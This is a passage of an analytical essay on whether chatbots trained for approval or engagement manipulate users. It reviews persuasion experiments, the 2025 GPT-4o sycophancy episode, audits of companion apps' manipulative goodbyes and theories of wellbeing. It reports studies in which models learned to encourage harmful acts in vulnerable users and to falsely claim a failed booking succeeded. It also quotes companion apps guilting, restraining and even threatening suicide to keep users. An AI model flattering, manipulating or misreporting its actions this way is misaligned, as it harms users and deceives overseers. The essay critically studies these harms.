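The policy is *π*, the reward at turn *t* is *r*, and *γ* usually makes later rewards count for a little less. The symbol 𝔼 means an average over the ways the conversation could go. Each reply also changes the state, which is the situation the next reply has to work in. In *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025), the state is everything both sides have written so far, and the user's next message is the environment's response, so the woman is part of the environment. That text has no direct record of her mood, her beliefs or her attachment to the chatbot,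 but they affect what she types next and whether she comes back, so a policy can earn more reward by changing them.

For example, suppose the reward is the total minutes of conversation over sixty evenings. Reply A helps the woman plan a call to her sister. It keeps her talking for 30 minutes tonight, but the sisters make up and she averages 5 minutes on each of the other 59 evenings, for a total of 325. Reply B tells her that her sister has never listened to her and that the chatbot always will. This puts her off a little and she leaves after 20 minutes, but she gradually becomes more attached and averages 15 minutes on each of the other evenings, for a total of 905. Reply B earns far more reward over the sixty evenings despite earning less tonight, entirely because it changes her.

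*Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) makes this argument about software that recommends videos or products. It treats people's preferences and beliefs as hidden parts of the state, and claims that policies which exploit changes in them are "bound to arise" when companies optimise for long-term engagement. This claim seems too strong, since a system also has to discover such a policy. The paper adds that, in theory, a system with a short horizon should not learn one, because preferences change too slowly for the effect to show up within that horizon.

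A chatbot that picks each reply for immediate approval can still change the woman, but only as a side effect. Looking further ahead isn't bad in itself, though. If the chatbot were rewarded for the sisters being on good terms after two months, it would choose reply A. Developers also have ordinary reasons to prefer a long horizon. *Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO* (2026) treats the pursuit of immediate reward as a defect in existing methods, and trains a model to explore users' traits and keep up long, high-quality conversations. The customer-service chatbot in *Towards Proactive Information Probing* (2026) learns to weigh the risk that a question will annoy someone now against the later value of the answer. Both systems train on simulated users. The reward for a health coach in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real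 Users* (2025) has several parts, including one for the user and one labelled "eng", presumably for engagement. Whether I should trust such a coach would depend a lot on the weight of that last part.

The same mathematics describes some people. A man who is kind to his neighbour all winter because he wants help with his roof in the spring is maximising total reward, and her goodwill is part of the state. A climber who patiently teaches a nervous friend to enjoy heights because he needs a climbing partner is doing the same. The climber doesn't seem to do anything wrong, and the neighbour would mind mainly if the man's kindness had been only a means of getting help. The mathematics describes most friends less well, because they care about the other person for her own sake and because she also changes what they want. A friend who noticed that the woman had stopped seeing her sister might start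 hoping for something other than more evenings together, whereas a system trained to maximise minutes would keep doing so until the company changed the reward.

It is also hard to say what a well-meaning policy should aim for. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models people whose standards change, partly because of the AI. The same reply can then be bad by one standard and good by another:

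$$R_{\text{week 1}}(\text{reply}) < 0 < R_{\text{week 9}}(\text{reply})$$

Here *R* is the value of a reply by the standards the woman holds that week. She might at first be horrified by the thought of confiding in a program every night and later be glad that she does. The paper compares eight ways of defining alignment in such cases and concludes that each either may fail to prevent undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. Friends and teachers face this problem too, but an advertiser who wants one sale mostly doesn't, because the advertisement has to work on her judgement as it is. A continuing policy can gain by changing her judgement first.

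### More persuasive than debating champions

The formal argument shows what a system could gain by changing people, but not how good AI systems are at it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. They weren't told whether their partner was an AI or a human. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

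In a study by Hackenburg and colleagues, ordinary people acting as persuaders moved opinion 4.7 points more than a comparison chat did. The winners of a persuasion tournament managed 7.2 points, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, managed 8.3. The AI systems moved opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After 43 of the debaters had practised against the AI and seen what it would have written in their place, they still trailed it by 4.1 points.

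The AI normally wrote 294 words per message in less than a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it lost its advantage over the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the 13 groups that Hackenburg and colleagues compared, the number of such claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. So the advantage seems to come mostly from quantity, which looks like a difference of degree. But quantity can affect whether someone is weighing reasons at all, since hardly anyone can check 37 claims in 14 minutes. Inaccurate claims were also about as closely linked to changes of opinion as accurate ones. Dow wouldn't count much of this as good persuasion, whether from the AI or the debaters.

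The fourth experiment measured behaviour. People could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 professional fundraisers. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence.

These results are better evidence about argument than about comfort. The AI systems were instructed to supply facts, and the human persuaders who said they relied more on stories, shared values or listening did no better than those who relied on facts. That could easily be different in a conversation about a quarrel with a sister rather than a public policy. The human persuaders were also strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues mention evidence that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective, so these results don't show that an AI would be more persuasive than a friend.

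### Advice that people like and don't follow

People can be very impressed by an AI's advice and still do what they would have done anyway. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant and some with nobody. Everyone knew whom they were meant to be talking to. After exclusions, 572 people remained, including the human advisors.

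People found the AI's advice far more convincing than the human advice (by 0.91 SD) and the AI more trustworthy (by 0.92 SD). Yet the average pledge was £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences could be due to chance. The results don't rule out an effect, since the AI's advice could have reduced the average pledge by about £10 compared with no advice, or raised it by about £1.

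Maier and colleagues told their chatbot to discuss the decision, while Hackenburg and colleagues told their fundraising AI to win a donation. This difference probably explains much of why only the fundraising AI raised more money, though the experiments also differed in the charity, the sum and what people knew about their conversation partner. In Maier and colleagues' lottery experiment, the chatbot affirmed people's plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisors. When the researchers asked the same model directly how it would split the money, it gave everything to charity all 20 times, but the sums it suggested to participants averaged £36.70.

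The more people felt that their advisor agreed with them, the less manipulative they found it (a correlation of about −0.4), and this was equally true of human and AI advisors. The correlation doesn't show that agreement causes trust, but people might well fail to notice a system that steered them while agreeing with them, which should worry anyone who relies on users to detect manipulation.

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, tested how a chatbot's hidden aims affect users' beliefs. Their 1,035 participants each chose an everyday question, such as what to do about feeling lonely, and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten turns. In some conversations, the model had secret instructions to pursue a harmful aim, such as making the user more dependent on AI. In others, it had a secret aim that was good for the user, or was neutral. Participants rated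 a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

A harmful aim roughly doubled the odds that someone's belief would move in the harmful direction. The average change of 15.7 points overstates the effect, because it ignores direction and includes people who talked to the neutral chatbot. The typical person's belief barely moved. Shen and colleagues also ran existing tools for detecting manipulation on the transcripts. Most of the scores were unrelated to how much people's beliefs changed, and the strongest correlation was only 0.14. This makes the privacy problem worse, because even an inspector who could read the woman's conversations might not be able to tell which ones had changed her mind.

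### Does it help to know the person?

The evidence that personal information makes influence much stronger is mixed, and a good deal of it points the other way. Shen and colleagues gave some of their chatbots a profile of the user, but they don't report that those chatbots changed beliefs more than the others. They also asked four language models to predict how far each person's belief would move. The predictions correlated with the real changes at 0.38 to 0.46, and adding the person's age, personality and values didn't consistently improve them. If a profile adds little to predictions of how someone will react, it may also add little to a chatbot's influence on that person.

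*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested personalisation by having 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot remembered nothing from day to day, another's received summaries of earlier conversations, and a third's received a profile based on a long questionnaire. People noticed the personalisation, but it didn't make them feel closer to the chatbot.

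People whose chatbot had a memory also gradually revealed more personal details than the group without personalisation, though they didn't describe their conversations as more intimate. The average count was 3.34 against 3.04, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Both personalised groups were less inclined to take the chatbot's advice after the first day. The chatbot with memory had nothing to remember yet, so knowing too much about people can't be the reason. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its different instructions may explain the result. After five days, the questionnaire group was more comfortable asking experts for advice than the group without personalisation, and perhaps friends too.

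Results from other experiments are also mixed. Akbulut and colleagues report that Matz and colleagues found in 2024 that messages matched to people's psychological profiles were noticeably more persuasive, while an earlier political study led by Hackenburg found only a small effect. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues found that people were more likely to see a chatbot as a friend when it had memory, but found no effect on their emotional health. None of these experiments tested a system with two months of a person's confidences and an incentive to exploit them.

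### Sixty evenings instead of one

Repetition had a larger effect than personalisation in Akbulut and colleagues' study. In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot with each session, found it more competent and useful, and became more willing to take its advice. The daily changes were small, but they all went in the same direction. Because the study had no comparison group that wrote in a diary or talked to a person, we can't tell how much of the change came from the chatbot and how much from getting used to the task. The topic also changed every day, and some topics may have led to more intimacy than others.

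The effects of a single conversation fade. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed participants from their three political experiments, five to ten months after they had taken part. Among the 2,782 who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. The effect on donations had also disappeared. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase these effects.

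A simple calculation shows why this matters so much. Suppose each evening's conversation moves a belief by *b* points, and a fraction *k* of the total effect remains the next evening. After enough evenings, the effect settles at

$$L = \frac{b}{1-k}$$

If each nightly push moves a belief by 2 points and half the effect is gone by the next evening, the belief ends up 4 points from where it started. If nine tenths of the effect remains, it ends up 20 points away. The same nightly push can therefore be trivial or very large, depending on how much of the effect lasts until the next evening, which none of these studies measured. The formula assumes that the sixtieth push works as well as the first, although people might get bored or might come to trust the chatbot more.

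Hackenburg and colleagues point out that it is hard to get people to have a 14-minute persuasive conversation outside a paid survey, but the woman opens the app every evening of her own accord.

### When the properties combine

None of these studies shows a difference in kind between AI influence and human persuasion. AI's advantage in skill is large but disappears at human speed, the effect of personal information is inconsistent, and the effect of repetition is real but hard to attribute. Within a single conversation, AI influence can reasonably be described as more of the same persuasion that humans use.

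The formal contrast suggests that the properties could matter more together than separately. Changing someone for later gain requires a continuing relationship, and it works better with feedback. Privacy makes it harder for others to object, and users can't easily object themselves if they don't know what the system is rewarded for. No study here combined all of these properties. Hackenburg and colleagues tested persuasion in separate conversations, where the persuader had no prior relationship with the user. Shen and colleagues gave their chatbot a hidden aim, but only for a single conversation. Akbulut and colleagues' chatbot had a memory and advised people for five days, but it had no other aim.

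The combination wouldn't be unique to machines. A romance scammer talks to the victim for months, learns what she longs for, adjusts to her replies, keeps the relationship secret and reveals nothing true about himself. A psychotherapist's influence is also continuous, personal, responsive, private and one-sided, and many people are better off for it. So influence can have all five properties without being manipulative. But together they remove most of what protects us when a friend or a politician tries to change our minds, such as other people overhearing or the other side having as much to lose. We let therapists have this kind of influence, but we expect them to be trained and supervised, and we expect their clients to have someone to complain to.

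To test whether the combination matters in practice, researchers could give two groups the same chatbot with the same memory for several months, but train one version to maximise total minutes of use and the other to get the best rating for each reply. A third group would have no chatbot. The researchers would then compare what people in each group believed, whom they talked to and how they felt. Giving the first version to lonely people would be hard to justify, since the study would be testing whether it harmed them. Experiments with simulated users avoid that problem, but they can only show that a harmful policy earns more reward, not how strongly it would affect a real person.

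## Does training for approval and engagement turn systems against their users?

Suppose the woman asks the chatbot whether she should write to her sister, and it could give either of two replies. In reply A, it asks what her sister might have been upset about and helps her write a short message. The sisters make peace. The woman rates the reply 7 out of 10 and, with less to talk about, comes back for 2 more sessions. In reply B, the chatbot tells her she has already been far more patient than most people would be. She rates this reply 9 and comes back for 12 more sessions, still not speaking to her sister.

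A company that trains its model on ratings will get more replies like B, and so will a company that trains on usage. Using both measures doesn't help. If *a* is the weight the company puts on ratings and *b* the weight it puts on sessions, then

$$\text{score}(B) - \text{score}(A) = a(9-7) + b(12-2) = 2a + 10b$$

B scores higher as long as the company puts some weight on either measure. For A to score higher, the company would have to add another measure, such as a point if the sisters are speaking again, weighted at more than 2*a* + 10*b*. But the company has the ratings and sessions on its own servers, and it knows only what the woman types about her sister.

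In the earlier example about minutes of conversation, the harmful reply scored higher only when the system counted minutes over sixty evenings. Here B gets the higher rating on the first evening, so even a system trained only for immediate approval would learn to give it.

Training can make a model flatter users even if nobody chooses flattery and the engineers never read reply A or reply B. Suppose the model starts by giving replies like B one time in ten, and each round of training doubles the odds of B against A. After four rounds it gives B 64% of the time, and after six rounds 88%.

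All these numbers are invented. They show what would happen if people rewarded flattery and companies trained on those rewards, and both conditions need evidence.

### Training on simulated users

Users who see through manipulation may not protect those who don't, because a model can learn to treat the two groups differently. Suppose 2% of users are like the woman and rate B 9 and A 7, while the other 98% see through B and rate it 5, against 8 for A. A model that treats everybody alike averages 7.98 with A and 5.08 with B, so training favours A. But a model that can tell the groups apart averages 8.02 by giving B to the 2% and A to everyone else. Training can produce this behaviour even though it raises the average by only 0.04.

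In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed in a simulation that training for approval can turn a model against its users. They retrained a small, safety-trained model from Meta over several rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they badly wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. When all of them rewarded encouragement, the model learned within a few rounds to encourage them. When only 2% did, the model learned to encourage those users and kept giving the rest appropriate advice.

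The model could identify vulnerable users because each conversation included some background on the user, which in 2% of cases hinted that the person was gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The result held even when the background gave no hint of gullibility. Paid raters are harder to target than someone who has confided in a chatbot for two months, because a model usually has no information about individual raters and can learn only what pleases them on average.

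In another setting, the chatbot tried and failed to book a ticket. Users tended to give bad ratings when they heard about the error, so the model learned to say the booking had gone through. Williams and colleagues then used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The lying stopped, but the model learned to talk people out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Adding safety examples to the training data did little for the therapy chatbot's users, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. The model that targeted 2% of users did no worse than the original on standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy (affirming a user's views or actions whether or not they merit it).

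The model's written reasoning was no better as a warning. When Williams and colleagues had the model reason in private before replying, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good. They caution that a model's written reasoning may not be what produces its reply.

The study's biggest weakness is that the researchers decided what the simulated users would reward. The study shows what training can do with exploitable feedback, but not how much such feedback real people give. It also lends little support to the worry about systems that plan far ahead. Exploratory runs with up to ten turns did not make the model noticeably more harmful than runs with one or two. Williams and colleagues attribute this to unstable training.

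Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on real users, and it is hard to see how anyone could do so ethically. The closest thing to such a test happened by accident less than six months later.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), as well as flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing it three days later.

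Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked good separately had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In the terms of the invented example, the company had been scoring something besides approval, but then let approval count for too much.

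Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no sycophancy test that a model had to pass before release, and it gave the users' response more weight than the testers' concerns. User approval probably contributed to the sycophancy and then made it harder to catch.

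OpenAI doesn't seem to have wanted this result. Its published rules for its models' behavior already discouraged sycophancy, and Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that OpenAI had deployed a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones it wanted. The programmer Simon Willison thought OpenAI's first explanation was rather thin, but in the passage he quotes in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company admits it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

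I wouldn't treat the episode as a clean experiment. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. The standing instructions may have mattered too, since OpenAI's first repair was to rewrite them. OpenAI's account includes no results for a version that differed only in the thumbs signal. The episode does show that a company with written rules against flattery, and plenty of tests, could release a flattering model to a service that 500 million people used each week.

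### Why people reward flattery

Users noticed the April update within days because it was so extreme, but milder flattery seems to be normal. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving someone or breaking the law.

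A preprint of the same study (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a test using 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people recount a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models told the writer they were not at fault in 51% of these cases. The forum's own rate is zero because of this selection, so the 51% measures how often the models disagreed with Reddit, which may be harsher than a friend would be. Still, the forum probably wasn't wrong in half of these cases.

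To test how flattery affects people, the researchers asked 800 participants to discuss a real conflict from their lives with an AI model over eight rounds. Half got a model that affirmed them about as often as commercial models do, and half got one that didn't. On scales from 1 to 7, people with the flattering model rated themselves about 1 point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair things. The flattering model also mentioned the other person less often, which may partly explain the effects. The effects held after the researchers accounted for personality and attitudes to AI, so they weren't confined to one obviously vulnerable group.

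People rated the flattering model's replies about half a point higher for quality, trusted the model more, and said they were more likely to use it again. The difference in ratings is smaller than the gap between 7 and 9 in the invented example, but it goes in the same direction, and training can amplify a small difference if it is consistent.

The researchers could not know who had been in the right in these conflicts, so some of the people who got affirmation may have deserved it. The experiment also measured people's willingness to apologise and their intention to return, not whether they did either. I therefore think the evidence that ratings favour replies like B is fairly good, but the evidence that usage favours them is weaker. Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to curb sycophancy because it drives engagement. That is plausible, but their experiment doesn't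 show that people actually return more often.

### Saying goodbye to six apps

Engagement is easier to measure directly when a user tries to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. They searched three sets of real conversations for about 60 common farewells, such as "gtg" and "talk to you later", and found at least one in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations. In the longest conversations, the rate could exceed half. So the software often gets a clear signal that a user is about to leave, most often from its heaviest users.

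They then audited six popular companion apps. For each app they ran 200 short conversations, in which GPT-4o wrote the user's side. After four exchanges the "user" said something like "I think I'll log off now", and two of the researchers classified the app's reply. These were the proportions that they judged emotionally manipulative:

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| **PolyBuzz** | 59.0% |
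| **Talkie** | 57.0% |
| **Replika** | 31.0% |
| **Character.ai** | 26.5% |
| **Chai** | 13.5% |
| **Flourish** | 0% |

The study's best-known figure, 37.4%, is the average for the first five apps. Including Flourish would lower it to 31.2%. Neither number measures how often real users get such replies, because both averages give every app equal weight, however many people use it, and real users don't all leave after four exchanges. The differences between apps are more informative than the average.

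De Freitas and colleagues sorted the replies into six tactics. The most common was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies hinted at something the user would miss, implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, or pressed the user to answer a question. Some role-played physically holding the user back, and a few ignored the goodbye and kept talking. The woman's chatbot did something similar when it asked her to stay.

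### What made people stay

To find out whether these replies work, De Freitas and colleagues built their own chatbot, Jessie, and paid 1,161 American adults to talk to it for 15 minutes. The software then told them to pick one of three goodbyes and send it. Jessie answered with either an ordinary farewell or one of five tactics, using wording taken from the audit. People could then leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

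In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange with an imaginary app. The exchange ended with either one of the same five lines or a neutral one, and participants rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table shows both sets of results.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
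| **Ordinary farewell** | – | 0.23 | 45.6 |
| **Leaving too soon:** "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% | 0.98 | 47.9 |
| **Hurt by neglect:** "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21.1% | 0.93 | 70.0 |
| **Pressure to answer:** "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 19.8% | 1.46 | 60.2 |
| **Fear of missing out:** "I want to say one more thing." | 15.5% | 3.60 | 43.0 |
| **Restraint:** "No, you're not going." | 13.4% | 1.59 | 73.8 |
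| **Ignoring the goodbye** | 3.2% | Not tested | Not tested |

(The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies used more than one tactic.)

Every tactic that the researchers tested kept people longer than an ordinary farewell did. According to the abstract, manipulative farewells raised engagement by up to 14 times, but from a low baseline. Most people who got an ordinary farewell sent nothing more, and the average was 0.23 messages. The most effective line raised the average number of messages to 3.6 and the average time from 16 seconds to 98. That is a large effect for one sentence, but it added less than a minute and a half.

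Much of the extra conversation also consisted of people trying to leave. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the conversations in which someone had sent at least one more message. In about three quarters, the person repeated that they were going, and in 43% they were polite about it. One user whom Jessie had "grabbed" by the arm offered to come back after eight that evening. Others were less patient, including one who wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

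The researchers asked everyone how they had felt just after Jessie's reply, and checked whether those feelings statistically accounted for the extra use. Enjoyment didn't, which counts against the defence a company might offer, that people stayed because they were having a good time. Guilt had no detectable role either. Curiosity did account for the extra use when Jessie had "one more thing" to say. Anger was linked to more messages and more words under every tactic, but not to more time, which fits people sending a quick, angry reply.

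This kind of analysis is weaker than the rest of the experiment because the researchers randomly assigned the replies but not the feelings. A follow-up with 1,160 people strengthens the evidence. Compared with an ordinary farewell, the "one more thing" line raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points on a 100-point scale, while enjoyment stayed about the same. The line worked equally well after 5 and 15 minutes of conversation.

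Making someone curious isn't necessarily manipulative. Novelists end chapters that way, and a friend who says "oh, one more thing" at the door usually has something to tell you. But Jessie's line came from a fixed script, with nothing in particular to follow it. I think that makes it a fair but mild example of manipulation as Klenk defines it, which is influence that disregards whether the person has a reason to stay.

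### Strangers and partners

The people in these experiments had never met Jessie, and they said goodbye because the researchers told them to, not because they had decided to leave. Some may have stayed because they thought it was part of the job, though they didn't know beforehand that they would get a bonus for the extra minutes. The effects could therefore look larger than they would be in ordinary life, where people who say goodbye usually want to leave.

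It could also make them look smaller. Guilt needs some sort of relationship, and people barely form one in 15 minutes with a stranger. We can learn very little about sixty evenings of contact from the difference between 5 and 15 minutes.

Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion when they were between 18 and 25. Most of them also shared parts of their chats. The companions coaxed them to keep talking, claimed to need their care, and sometimes begged for their love or pushed unwanted sexual conversations. When one user suggested ending the relationship, the companion threatened suicide.

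A message like that would put far more pressure on someone than anything Jessie wrote. But Chen and Hiniker recruited on sites such as Reddit and Discord, and approached some people who had already posted about their experiences, so we can't tell how common such messages are. We also don't know how much longer any of these people stayed because of what the companion wrote. So far, researchers have measured that effect only on strangers, not on partners.

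### Flourish shows it can be done differently

Flourish produced no manipulative goodbyes in 200 attempts, so its true rate in conversations like these is probably below about 1.5%. A companion app can therefore be friendly without manipulating users who say goodbye.

It is less clear why Flourish was different. The reason could be that it is a wellness app, that a public benefit corporation runs it, or that, unlike the other five apps, it sold no premium extras at the time. Flourish is also only one app, and De Freitas and colleagues included it because they expected it to behave well.

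The two worst apps, PolyBuzz and Talkie, carried adverts, which can earn an app more from every extra minute. But Chai carried them too, and it had the lowest rate of the five commercial apps, well below Replika and Character.ai, which had none. If money were the whole explanation, you might expect all three apps with adverts to be the worst, but six apps are too few to prove much either way.

### Would users punish the tactics?

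If clingy chatbots drive people away, companies have a reason to fix them without being forced to. The table partly supports this argument. Three of the five tactics clearly raised people's intention to quit, and the line about "not going" raised it by 28 points. People who read that line were also more inclined to warn others about the app and to think the company deserved a lawsuit.

But the "one more thing" line, which kept people longest, didn't raise their intention to quit. Neither did "You're leaving already?", an example of the most common tactic in the audit. So if companies responded to this kind of pressure, they would drop the crude tactics and keep the effective one. The participants were also reading about an imaginary app. A real user with two months of shared history has more to lose by leaving, and may put up with a lot before quitting.

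De Freitas told Karpas that people aren't very good at detecting manipulation that works through fear of missing out. That seems a little too strong, because participants who read the "one more thing" line did rate it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, though they didn't hold it against the company. Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), a summary of the research for a university webinar, reports that curiosity is less likely to keep people in a conversation when they perceive a manipulative intention. That would give users some defence, provided they suspect something at the time and not only when a researcher asks them.

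### "We don't optimise for time spent"

A developer can also reply that it doesn't train its models to maximise time spent, which may well be true for a general-purpose assistant. When a user pays a fixed monthly subscription, each message she sends adds to the company's computing costs, so the company has little reason to prolong her use, though it has good reason to want her to renew. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes the company's aim for ChatGPT as helping people explore ideas, make decisions or envision possibilities.

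This reply answers only half of the worry. According to OpenAI, the problem in April 2025 had to do with approval and didn't require anyone to reward minutes of use. In the invented example, too, B is still ahead by 2*a* when *b* is zero.

A company can also select for engagement after training, when it chooses which model to release. OpenAI says it looks at "usage patterns", along with ratings and side-by-side preferences, when it tests a new model on a small group of users. It doesn't explain which patterns, or whether more use counts in a model's favour. There are harmless reasons to look, since a sudden drop in use probably means that something has broken. But if a company kept releasing whichever version people used most, it would, over enough releases, select for engagement nearly as surely as training would, even if it left time out of the reward entirely.

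I would want a developer to list the signals it uses in training, their rough weights, and the measures that decide which version it releases. It should also say what happens when users like a version that expert testers don't. OpenAI has partly answered that last question. After the April update, it committed to blocking a launch over problems such as sycophancy, even when the results of user tests are good.

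### Did anybody intend it?

An app's messages alone don't show that somebody designed them to trap people. Chen and Hiniker write that these systems "are designed to hold onto users tightly", but their evidence is users' recollections and the companions' messages. De Freitas and colleagues also draw conclusions about the companies' conduct rather quickly from the apps' messages, though they acknowledge near the end that they don't know how the behaviour arises.

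A chatbot could have picked up "Please don't leave" from novels or from its training, but an engineer could also have put it in the standing instructions, or another user could have written it into the character. That last possibility is a problem for the audit, because on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai the researchers talked to a random selection of popular characters. A possessive goodbye from a character written as a possessive boyfriend is weaker evidence about the company than the same goodbye from Replika's single companion. The company still bears some responsibility, since it chooses which characters to show people.

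An app's features are better evidence of what a company wants than its language model's behaviour, because somebody has to decide to build them. *Playing Games with My Heart* examined five companion apps screen by screen and found that HiWaifu shows a pop-up whenever a user closes a chat, suggesting similar characters to talk to. Linky has daily tasks and a game centre with slot machines, which are probably there to keep people in the app.

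The same researchers call an interface a dark pattern if it manipulates people's choices or information to benefit the designer at the expense of the user's welfare, regardless of what the designer intended. Like the incentives that Carroll and colleagues describe, this definition helps more with fixing products than with assigning blame. To show that a company was worse than careless, you would need its instructions to the model, its training signals and the results of its tests on users.

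Failing that, somebody could repeat the audit. The companies have had a year to read about how their apps handle goodbyes, so a second set of bad results would be harder to blame on ignorance.

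## Is what users choose good for them?

A company that built its chatbot to bring people back can still argue that they return because they benefit. A woman who used the app on sixty evenings could have deleted it on any of them, and she knows more about those evenings than any researcher does. This defence goes further than the argument that adults may choose their own companions, since she could have a right to choose something that does her no good.

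The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* explains that because pleasure is hard to measure and compare, economists came to treat wellbeing as the satisfaction of preferences, and to infer people's preferences from their choices. This works well enough for goods like bread, but whether it works for a chatbot depends partly on what wellbeing is.

### Pleasure, desire and a list of goods

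Philosophers usually sort theories of wellbeing into three families, following Derek Parfit. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* quotes his definitions but argues for a more expansive scheme. Hedonistic theories hold that the best thing for someone is whatever would make her life happiest. Desire theories hold that it is whatever would best fulfil her desires throughout her life. Objective list theories hold that certain things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for her whether or not she wants them.

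A hedonist would add up the woman's pleasure over her whole life and subtract her pain. Comfort at midnight and every later evening she enjoys count in the chatbot's favour, and a tired morning or a year without her sister counts against it. Her return each night is evidence about the total only if she comes back for the pleasure.

Many people reject hedonism because of Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give you any experiences you liked for the rest of your life while you believed they were real. Nozick thought that plugging in would be a big mistake, because we want to do things, not just seem to do them. A user who believed that her chatbot loved her would be partly in that position, but the woman isn't, because she knows it is a program.

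Desire theories seem to support the company's case most. On the simplest version, a user is better off whenever she gets what she currently wants, so the fact that she returns almost settles whether the product is good for her. Parfit's best-known objection involves a drug that gives no pleasure but causes a strong desire for more of it every morning. The drug is free and always available, and going without it hurts. Hardly anyone believes that taking up this drug would improve your life, but it would if wellbeing were simply the number of satisfied desires, because you would satisfy a strong desire every day.

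Defenders of desire theories reply that what people want for their lives as a whole should take priority, and most people don't want to be addicts. This doesn't settle the case of a monk who entered a monastery as a small child and chooses to stay because he can't imagine life outside. Someone who has never had a close friend might choose a chatbot for a similar reason. So some philosophers count only the desires a person would have if she knew all the facts. But John Rawls imagined a brilliant mathematician who understands her options perfectly and still most wants to count blades of grass. Some philosophers accept that counting grass would be the best life for her.

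On an objective list theory, the woman could enjoy the chatbot, want it and endorse it on reflection, yet still be missing something, most obviously a friend. Critics call such theories elitist because they involve telling people what is good for them. One compromise is that friendship benefits a person only if she also enjoys or wants it, so the woman wouldn't be better off with a friend she couldn't stand.

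Only the simplest desire theory of well-being implies that a user's choosing something is close to her benefiting from it. On all other theories, her choices are evidence of what is good for her, and the strength of that evidence depends on how she made them.

### What she wants at midnight

People often want incompatible things at once. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) describes four layers of preference: short-term wants, practical goals, a sense of who one is, and general values such as security or kindness. A usage log might record the woman's wish for another reply at midnight, but not that she might also want to be fit for work tomorrow and think of herself as someone who doesn't let her sister down.

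Economists have also found that people give extra weight to whatever is immediate. When two rewards are both far off, people plan to wait for the larger, later one, but they take the smaller one once it is available.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) builds this conflict into a model of a person using a platform. An impulsive system 1 and a reflective system 2 share control of when to stop. For system 2, item *t* is worth its value *v* multiplied by a factor *I* that shrinks as the session goes on. To apply this to the woman, subtract a cost *c* for the sleep each exchange takes from her:

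$$\text{benefit of } n \text{ exchanges} = \sum_{t=1}^{n} (I_t v_t - c)$$

Suppose a user, on reflection, values six exchanges at 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 and 0 points, and values what she gives up for each at 5. If she stops after three, she gains 9 points. If she continues on impulse through all six, she gains nothing, but the company logs twice the engagement.

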